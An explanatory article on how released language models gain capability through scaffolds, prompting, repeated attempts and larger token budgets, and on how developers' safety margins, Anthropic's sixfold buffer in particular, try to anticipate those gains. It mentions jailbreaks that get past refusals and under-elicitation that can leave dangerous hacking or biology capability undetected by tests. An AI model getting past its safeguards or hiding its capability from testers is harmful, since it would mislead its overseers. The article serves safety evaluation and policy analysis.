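# Capability gains discovered after an AI model's release, and the safety margins meant to anticipate them

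## How can a released model become more capable without retraining?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar products, is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights during training, a long and expensive computation over text and other data. Training has normally ended by the time a developer releases the model, either by offering it to customers over the internet or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The weights then stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

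People can get more out of a released model as users find better ways to phrase requests and programmers write software that lets it search the web or run code. This matters for safety because developers test for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, mostly before release. Those tests measure what the model can do with the methods the testers used at the time. Some developers have therefore promised to leave a margin between what a model can do in their tests and the level they judge dangerous. Whether that margin is wide enough depends on the size and source of later gains.

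### Getting more out of fixed weights

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task. Much of that effort goes into the software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness. On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. A scaffold gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. The choice of scaffold can matter a good deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a benchmark of real software faults. The same model fixed 23.2% of them in one scaffold and 38.8% in another, though the comparison is loose because different teams reported the scores.

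Other gains come from techniques that use more computation at inference time, when the trained model is answering. The model can reason at greater length or try again after a failure. Testers usually limit this computation by capping the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the whole family a name, post-training enhancements, and sorted it into five overlapping kinds:

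- Tool use: the model looks up yesterday's football result in a web browser instead of guessing it.
- Prompting: a user who wants to split a restaurant bill tells the model to work "step by step", and it makes fewer slips.
- Scaffolding: a program such as AutoGPT, popular in 2023, has the model break "plan my trip" into smaller jobs, store the list and work through it.
- Choosing among solutions: the model answers the same sum seventy times. If fifty answers are "5" and twenty are "4", the program submits "5".
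- Data generation: the model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and the ones that work become new training material.

Some of the methods listed change the model's weights, so "without retraining" needs a qualification. Teaching a model to use a browser, or training it on its own puzzles, requires fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that Davidson and colleagues estimate typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune a model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders can fine-tune it only as far as the developer sells that service. Prompting, most scaffolding and simple voting leave the weights unchanged.

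*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves "elicitation" for further training that makes a model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and uses "creation" for training that extends what it can reach. The distinction is useful for explaining a gain, but it matters less for assessing misuse, because the danger depends on the whole system, including the model's scaffold and tools such as a browser.

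### Ten attempts at one task

Repeated attempts make a model more likely to solve a task at least once. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so its chance of at least one success is about 65%. That chance rises to 88% with 20 attempts and 99% with 44. In general, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate for a single attempt.

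That formula applies to one task, while a benchmark score is an average over many. A model might score 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. Ten attempts would then leave its score at 10%. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between this case and one where the model has the same chance of solving every task. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts accumulate, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems improves more slowly, because a benchmark usually contains some problems that the model almost never solves on one try.

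A correct answer among ten is also of little use to somebody who can't identify it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) called the share of problems with at least one correct answer "coverage" and the ability to pick that answer out "precision". In software, tests can pick out the correct answer. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, although 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised a small Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but majority voting and automatic scoring of the answers never gained more than about one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it misses a correct one that turns up once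 in a hundred attempts.

Newer models still gain more from repeated attempts when their answers are checked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute let six models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, but 9.3 points when it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Even the lower figure overstates what a real user would gain, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was correct, and a user would have to pick one.

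Dangerous tasks also differ in how quickly someone can tell whether an attempt worked. A person trying to break into a computer usually learns quickly whether an attack has worked, while a person following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to discover a mistake. So a test that allows one attempt per task probably understates the danger more in hacking than in biology.

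### Frameworks, thresholds and margins

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and many of the measures are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a key part of these frameworks as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a certain step if a model reaches a certain level of capability.

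A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a framework might set it at the point where a model gives substantial help to a person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that directly, so developers choose tests that stand in for it and decide which scores should cause concern.

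A capability margin, or buffer, is the distance a developer keeps between a model's tested capability and the threshold, to allow for later gains and test errors. If the threshold were solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, a developer with a margin of 20 points would bring in the stronger safeguards at 30%. Davidson and colleagues recommended such buffers because they regarded any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound, which future enhancements could raise. They suggested creating one by lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass.

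They also thought that a developer who watches how customers use a model, and can cut off a risky use, may need a smaller margin. This works only while the model runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer can't monitor or cut off uses of published weights. Outsiders can check a margin afterwards only if they know how big it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' policies, asked for that figure. It also asked developers to account for reasoning models, whose users can often get more capability by paying for more computation.

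### Why a later tester may get more than the developer did

Suppose the model in the invented case scored 28% before release, and a year later an outside team gets 45% from the same weights. The 17-point gain could have happened in three ways, with quite different implications for the developer's safety margin.

The technique may have existed at the time without the developer using it. This is called under-elicitation, and it can result from something as simple as a poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who tried only the minimal connection would have published a score that mostly reflected that connection. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do describes a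 testing configuration unless it also explains how the testers tried to bring the capability out.

A later team may also get better results from a technique the developer already used by giving it a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues raised token budgets far above the usual ones while keeping the models and scaffold the same. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from one million tokens to ten million added 11.7 points on average, though the gains varied widely and the set had only 12 problems. On two software benchmarks that already had large budgets, more tokens added little. The results most relevant to safety came from hacking exercises, where all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. It would be harsh to call every case like this negligence, since any test has to stop somewhere. But testers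 can plot the score against the number of tokens used, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test ended and therefore isn't a ceiling.

The last possibility is that someone invented the technique after the model's release. The scaffold in *StarHarness* (2026) comes close to a clean example. It was published in August 2026 and developed by automated search using GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March, so it can't have existed before the model did. It raised GPT-5.4's score on ITBench, a benchmark of computer-operations work, from 40.0% to 75.0%. New models can also improve the performance of old ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large gains on puzzles about what other people believe when strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. Many of the weaker models still failed the hardest puzzles, which involved deception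 and several layers of belief, and the paper concludes that scaffolding does not replace raw reasoning ability.

Only gains from later inventions directly test the forecast behind a safety margin. A developer that sets aside 20 points for future gains is predicting that nobody will invent anything worth more than 20 points before the next round of tests. Gains from a tool that already existed don't test that prediction. If the outside team got its 17 points by switching on an ordinary web browser, the model could already do 45% on release day, and the developer had five points of room below the 50% threshold when it believed it had 22. The model would have stayed below the threshold, but most of the margin would have been used to cover the developer's mistake, leaving little for the inventions it was meant to cover. Gains from a larger token budget similarly show that the original figure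 was too low for an attacker with more money, but they don't test the forecast.

These categories are hard to separate in practice. StarHarness started from a baseline scaffold's score of 40.0%, which a determined tester in March might have beaten with methods available then. Some of the 35-point gain may therefore be due to under-elicitation. Measuring how much came from new methods would require comparing the later result with the best anyone could have achieved on release day for the same money, and published comparisons seldom include that figure.

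Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users regularly find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. If a jailbreak extracts instructions for a nerve agent, the safeguard was weak, but the model could already produce the instructions, and a capability test should have found them. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends giving outside testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the refusals. If that version produces the instructions as readily as the jailbroken one, the jailbreak has revealed nothing new about capability. A developer who tests only the public version may record a refusal as an inability, and anyone who later removes the refusals will seem to have made the model more capable. That apparent gain belongs with under-elicitation, because the developer had access to a version without refusals from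 the start.

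## How large are the gains from new techniques?

A 17-point gain might require a far better model on a set of difficult hacking tasks, but only a slightly larger one on an easier test. Comparing techniques across benchmarks therefore requires a common unit. Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain in December 2023, in the same paper that named post-training enhancements. It is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the improvement a technique gives.

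### Converting points into training computation

Compute-equivalent gain relies on the fact that models usually score higher when developers train them with more computation. A model trained with computation C scores S(C) without the technique, and adding the technique raises its score to S'. Without the technique, a model would need training computation C' to reach that score, so S(C') = S'. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C.

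Suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points to a model's score on some benchmark, and that a new prompt adds 6 points. The prompt's gain is then 10^(6/10), or about 4, meaning that it raises this model's score on this benchmark as much as training with about four times the computation would. Doubling the points squares the gain, so a technique that added 12 points would have a gain of 10^1.2, or about 16.

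Developers use training computation as a rough measure of how advanced a model is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the usual refinement in a newsletter post. This is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed. If a developer's new methods reach a given level with a third of the computation, its effective compute is three times the computation it used. The compute-equivalent gain measures later techniques on a similar scale. A technique with a gain of 4 improves a model as much as four times the training computation would, at least on the benchmark used to measure it.

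### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues took fourteen techniques from published papers and, without running experiments of their own, looked for cases in which a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, for example, is a model with about 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train. The tools must therefore have improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

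Where the papers offered no such pair, the survey estimated the gain from how scores rose with training computation. For example, researchers trained a model to check every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, and accuracy rose by 8 points. In the same setting, 200 times more training computation had added 20 points. If each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, checking every step improved accuracy as much as multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

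The survey's results for each type include these:

| Type | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
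| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing among solutions | A fine-tuned copy of the model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Data generation | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | Unchanged |
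| Data generation | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues wrote in their summary that some techniques match the gains from 5 to 20 times more training computation at less than 1% of the cost. The 1% covers only the computation for fine-tuning, not the researchers' labour or the extra cost of running the model. For some techniques, the cost of each answer rose a hundredfold or more. That increase would matter a great deal to a company that answers millions of questions a day, but hardly at all to somebody who needs a single working piece of malicious code, because one answer costs so little.

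When a benchmark had results for several pairs of models, the survey normally kept the pair with the highest gain, so its figures describe favourable cases. Such figures suit a safety margin fairly well, since a margin has to be large enough to cover the technique that works best on a dangerous task, but they exaggerate how much a typical technique improves a model across tasks.

### Problems with the measure

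A technique's compute-equivalent gain depends on the task. Toolformer's tools included one for translation, yet it showed no significant improvement at translation, so its gain there was about 1. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on people's demonstrations and preferences, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions, which was the aim of the fine-tuning, but showed no improvement on many standard language tests. A developer therefore can't use a mathematics benchmark to determine how much new techniques might add to a model's knowledge of pathogens.

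The figure also depends on the models in the comparison. Davidson and colleagues got their estimate of over 9 for step-by-step reasoning from PaLM, a family of Google models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. Its extra training computation therefore improved its performance less than it should have, which made step-by-step reasoning look better by comparison. When they repeated the calculation with newer models, the gain on seven benchmarks was between 1.2 and 2. Most of those tests involved less mathematics, which may explain part of the drop. On an eighth benchmark, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the calculation produced a meaningless 0.05, even though step-by-step reasoning had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

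Estimates of large gains are especially uncertain because they require extrapolating the relationship between training computation and performance beyond the data. On a benchmark of questions that need several facts, LATS scored 71 and an older scaffold scored 32, a difference of 39 points. The only available evidence of how much additional training computation improves scores was that GPT-4, with roughly ten times the computation, scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. That gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the tenfold increase had been worth 20 points, the gain would be about 90. For one Google model, the same method gave a gain of 1.2 million from combining training on mathematics papers with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues regarded estimates of this kind as implausibly high.

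C' also becomes enormous when extra training barely raises a score. Any technique that helps at all then gets a high figure, which is mostly due to how little training helps on that test. For many agent tasks, the gain can't be meaningfully converted into training compute, because a language model without a scaffold can't break into a computer or run a laboratory robot, however much compute went into its training. Tests for dangerous capabilities often use such tasks.

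The gain from a technique may also change as models grow. In an example from the Epoch AI post, the Transformer, the design underlying current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 compared with an older kind of network at a very small scale, and by a factor of 26 with thirty times more computation. That example concerns training methods, but Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern in some later techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, which often helped larger models more. A gain measured on a model from 2022 could therefore understate what the same technique would do for a much larger one.

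Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques for the same task usually fix some of the same mistakes, which makes their combined gain smaller than the product of their separate gains. However, few of the papers they found reported both separate and combined results. In the worked example, two techniques that each added 6 points would have gains of about 4 each. If they added 12 points together, their combined gain would be about 16, the product of the two. If they overlapped and added only 9 points together, it would be about 8.

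DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, provides rare evidence of how techniques combine. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a version with about a billion weights. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. The order may have affected which techniques appeared useful. Even so, multiplying gains measured separately would be a poor way to predict their combined effect.

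The survey is good evidence that cheap techniques often improved performance, on the tasks they suited, about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, though it is weak evidence for any particular figure. It is hard to update because, according to Epoch AI, developers have published too little about their spending on post-training for anyone to work out a reliable trend. More recent studies also mostly report gains in other units, such as points, money or the length of task a model can finish.

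### Better scaffolds, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models act on their own, measured how much scaffolding could add to GPT-4 (METR, 2024). It gave several versions of the model the same simple scaffold and a set of 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or looking up an obscure fact. The version straight from main training completed about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's further training had raised that to about 30% by the June 2023 version. METR's best agent improved by roughly as much when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5.

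METR then spent considerable effort improving the scaffold. It rewrote the prompts, added better tools and built a version in which the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked one. The score rose another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds running the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

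The comparison probably overstates the benefit of OpenAI's training a little, since METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's paid service, and few of its tasks resembled dangerous ones, where OpenAI might have left more room for improvement. METR cautiously concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for gains.

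By 2026, AI developers were selling elaborate scaffolds of their own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming assistants, each tuned for its company's own models, and people often assumed that they would beat general-purpose scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this assumption by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, which is little more than a basic loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before taking one.

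METR found no significant difference for either model. To see how far chance could explain the results, it recalculated the horizons on many random samples of them. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result.

This null result has limits. Companies design these products for work alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thought modest changes to the prompts might moderately improve both products. METR also compared scaffolds that competent people had built for similar work, so the result provides little evidence about the difference between a good scaffold and a bad one, or between a general scaffold and one made for a single kind of task.

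In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared general scaffolds with scaffolds built for a specific benchmark and found much larger effects. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results that often includes the same model in both kinds of scaffold. In the most extreme cases, the model reached the same accuracy in the specialist scaffold for about a hundredth of the price. They compared this to roughly two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year.

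The benefits varied by benchmark and model. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests the work of a general assistant, it improved some models and made others worse. All these effects were measured against one general scaffold, and their size depends on that choice. Some specialist scaffolds may also exploit quirks of their benchmark that don't occur in real work. But an attacker who only wants to break into one type of system doesn't need a scaffold that works for everything and could reasonably build a specialist one. METR's comparison doesn't show how much that would add.

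A larger recent difference, this time in accuracy, came from changing what information a model could retain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

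In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) reported Astra's scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a custom adapter on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing the model. The 37-point difference therefore compares two ways of running the same model and does not measure progress over time. Many news reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison and acknowledged that TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

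Memory mattered more here than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On games solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to keep working out the same rules.

OpenAI had also described the technique before Astra came out. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Anyone who took 62.7% as the most Astra could do would therefore have under-elicited it by leaving out methods that were already available. The Standard harness is still useful for ranking models, because it tests every company's models under the same conditions,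 but a safety test needs to find the conditions in which one model does best.

### More tokens in hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied larger token budgets most closely in hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

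The difference could easily move a model past a capability threshold, and it wouldn't cost an attacker much. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. But further progress would be expensive, because going from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens if the same pattern continued.

A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect on time horizons, here the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, new releases would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold increase. A tester who used the smaller budget could therefore get results more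 than a year behind those of someone who used the larger budget on the same model.

Tests with small token budgets miss a model's ability on the hardest tasks first, because longer work needs more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's tests of seven models on two such simulated attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's performance was still improving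 at 100 million tokens.

In other subjects, the gains are much smaller or depend on the starting token budget. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for difficult medical conversations from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and scores rose by only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. For programming, AISI reported an improvement of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens on two benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found much smaller gains on the same two, 1.3 and 0.3 points, because they started from the largest budgets that testers normally use, and most of the available gain had already appeared by that point. The two sets of results are therefore consistent, and a reported gain from extra tokens is hard to interpret without the starting budget.

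### Do newer models need less scaffolding?

Developers increasingly train models to do things that users once had to set up themselves. In 2022, people got better answers by asking a model to reason step by step, but current reasoning models do this without being asked. If developers keep building useful techniques into training, outsiders should find smaller gains after release, and developers could keep smaller safety margins.

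METR's results give this view some support. In the 2024 study, OpenAI's training added 26 points to GPT-4's score, while METR's scaffolding added 8. Two years later, Opus 4.5 did about as well in a basic loop as in Claude Code, which has detailed instructions and can delegate parts of a task to copies of the model. Elaborate planning by the scaffold doesn't seem to add much when the model can already plan.

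Even strong models can still gain a lot from help with memory. Astra was among the strongest models in the world when it gained 37 points from a harness that preserved its reasoning. Long attempts depend on similar help, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and would otherwise run out of room. To let models use budgets of many millions of tokens, McFadyen and colleagues added a simple step to the scaffold that replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

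Newer models also tend to benefit more from long attempts. On the FrontierMath problems, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' test stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. In the hacking tests with Irregular, older models also gained less from extra tokens, although AISI couldn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A budget that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, even if the new model needs fewer instructions.

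Gundlach and colleagues thought it more likely that scaffolds would stay important, or become more so, than that stronger models would eventually build whatever tools they need. One reason is that a company can train a model inside its own scaffold and adjust each to suit the other. They had no direct evidence that this explained the strong results of Claude models in Claude Code, and METR's comparison found no such advantage for Opus 4.5. If this practice becomes important, an independent tester with a good general scaffold could still miss some of what the model can do for the company's customers.

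The evidence so far suggests that newer models need less help with reasoning and planning but still gain a great deal from memory and longer attempts. A developer that sees little benefit from a new prompt shouldn't use that result to justify a smaller safety margin before it has also tried preserving the model's reasoning and raising the token budget until the score stops improving.

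## What happened to Anthropic's capability buffer?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That version included a sixfold capability margin, measured in effective compute. Anthropic removed the figure thirteen months later, and the version in force since July 2026 has no stated margin. Anthropic explained each change, often by citing how little anyone could reliably measure, but its explanations justify some changes better than others.

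### A factor of six

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested whether it might survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model got close to ASL-3 before stronger safeguards were ready.

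Stopping in time is difficult because thorough tests take a while, and a model may keep improving during them. Anthropic therefore aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. It promised to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

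How much room the buffer left for better elicitation depended on whether the model was still in training. Suppose the danger level is 600 units of effective compute, so the tests are designed to detect models at 100 units or more. A model tested just below 100 units passes, and Anthropic can keep training it until the next test at 400. Just before that test, the model is only a factor of 1.5 (600/400) below the danger level. If somebody then finds a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 2, the model performs like one trained with about 800 units and has crossed the danger level before the next test.

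A released model stays at 100 units, so it has the full sixfold margin. The same scaffold would raise it to 200, which should set off the alarm at the next test but is still well below 600.

Both figures describe the best case. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the tests. If the model gained another 20% in that time, it would reach 480 units and have a factor of 1.25 left. The sixfold figure for released models also assumes that the testers got as much out of the model as existing techniques allowed. If they missed a technique with a gain of 3, the model was really at 300 units, and only a factor of 2 remained for new techniques. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, favourable cases had gains of 5 to 20, so one very good technique could use up the entire buffer.

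Anthropic relied on the buffer to cover elicitation techniques invented later, although it didn't choose the number six with them in mind. If it discovered that its testers had under-elicited a released model that could pass the tests for the next safety level, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether. It also thought that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to allow for the pace of new elicitation techniques.

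It is less clear how long Anthropic had to keep looking for such problems. It promised to run the tests every three months "during model training and fine-tuning", which might not cover a released model that its engineers had stopped working on.

### The 1% rule and the pass mark

Version 1.0 also contained a 1% figure, which Anthropic later described as the share of computation to use for elicitation. In the original text, it was part of the definition of ASL-3. A model qualified if it already had a dangerous capability, or if post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost could give it one. A model that cost $100 million to train would therefore qualify if $900,000 of fine-tuning could make it dangerous. Testers would presumably have to spend on that scale to rule this out, which may be why Anthropic later treated the figure as a budget.

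Anthropic limited this definition to the best techniques it knew of at the time of testing, and relied on the buffer and the repeated tests to cover techniques invented later. Under the definition, a model's refusals also couldn't keep it out of ASL-3, since anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove them by fine-tuning for less than 1% of the training cost.

Anthropic then had to translate its sixfold buffer into a test threshold. For the autonomy tests, it listed five provisional tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to a piece of web software. The model had ten tries at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and passed the task if it succeeded once. It reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic said it chose this threshold, which it called conservative, to implement the buffer.

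The ten tries gave some protection against later gains. Anthropic reasoned that if a model succeeded 10% of the time, somebody could probably make it far more reliable fairly easily. With a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent tries, a model has a 65% chance of passing any given task, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, which would set off the alarm.

But none of this established that models would reach the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute that would make them dangerous. The real factor might have been 2 or 20 instead of 6. To work it out, Anthropic would have needed to know how scores on these tasks rise with effective compute, and how much effective compute makes a model dangerous. Neither was known for most dangerous tasks, and the compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness.

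### The October 2024 disclosures

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and reported four shortfalls. Two were mostly procedural. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late, and it had replaced the provisional autonomy tasks without amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an amendment. The other two affected the safety margin. Anthropic had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and it had not explicitly designed the tests in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

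The missing techniques included step-by-step prompting (chain-of-thought) and submitting the best of several answers (best-of-N). Step-by-step prompting was already common, so leaving it out was simply under-elicitation. The effect of leaving it out depends on the model and the test. Davidson and colleagues found gains of 1.2 to 2 for newer models, which would have cut a sixfold buffer to between three and five. Their favourable estimate of over 9 would have used up the buffer. However, those figures come from other companies' models, and Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. It had recorded the gaps in an internal report and said it was now tracking them systematically, but it gave no scores that outsiders could use to check its judgement.

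Anthropic said it had relied on observation and rough estimates for the buffer because its techniques weren't yet good enough for confident predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but accepted that it might later need quantitative predictions.

That argument is reasonable for the next training run, because testers can see a threshold coming if each fourfold increase in effective compute adds a similar amount to the score. It is weaker for released models, because a new scaffold can raise a score in a single step without more training. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness is an example. Anthropic's overall claim of minimal risk may still have been correct, since a missing buffer does little harm if a model is far from the threshold. Anthropic judged that all its models at the time needed only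 ASL-2 safeguards, but readers largely had to trust the company about how far those models were from the threshold.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list, because outsiders would have struggled to find these gaps themselves. The list also shows that Anthropic never fully implemented the sixfold buffer in its policy, since the tests in at least one domain did not include it.

### Headroom without a number

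Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on the same day, dropping the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, from March and May 2025, changed some thresholds and security rules but kept the new approach to margins.

Under these versions, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute had increased fourfold, as measured by automated tests in risky subjects, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since the last assessment. Anthropic counted months because it had no way to measure the combined effect of the new methods. It would run the preliminary check on both new and existing models, but only "as needed".

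In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Ordinary progress in prompts, scaffolds and similar methods shouldn't be enough to bring the model to the threshold. A technique was widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. A free scaffold on the internet would count.

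In a footnote, Anthropic promised to leave "headroom" in case somebody stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. It didn't say how much and wrote that estimating such effects was very difficult. The footnote didn't cover the possibility that customers might build a much better scaffold around the unmodified model, although the wider test about surprising advances would.

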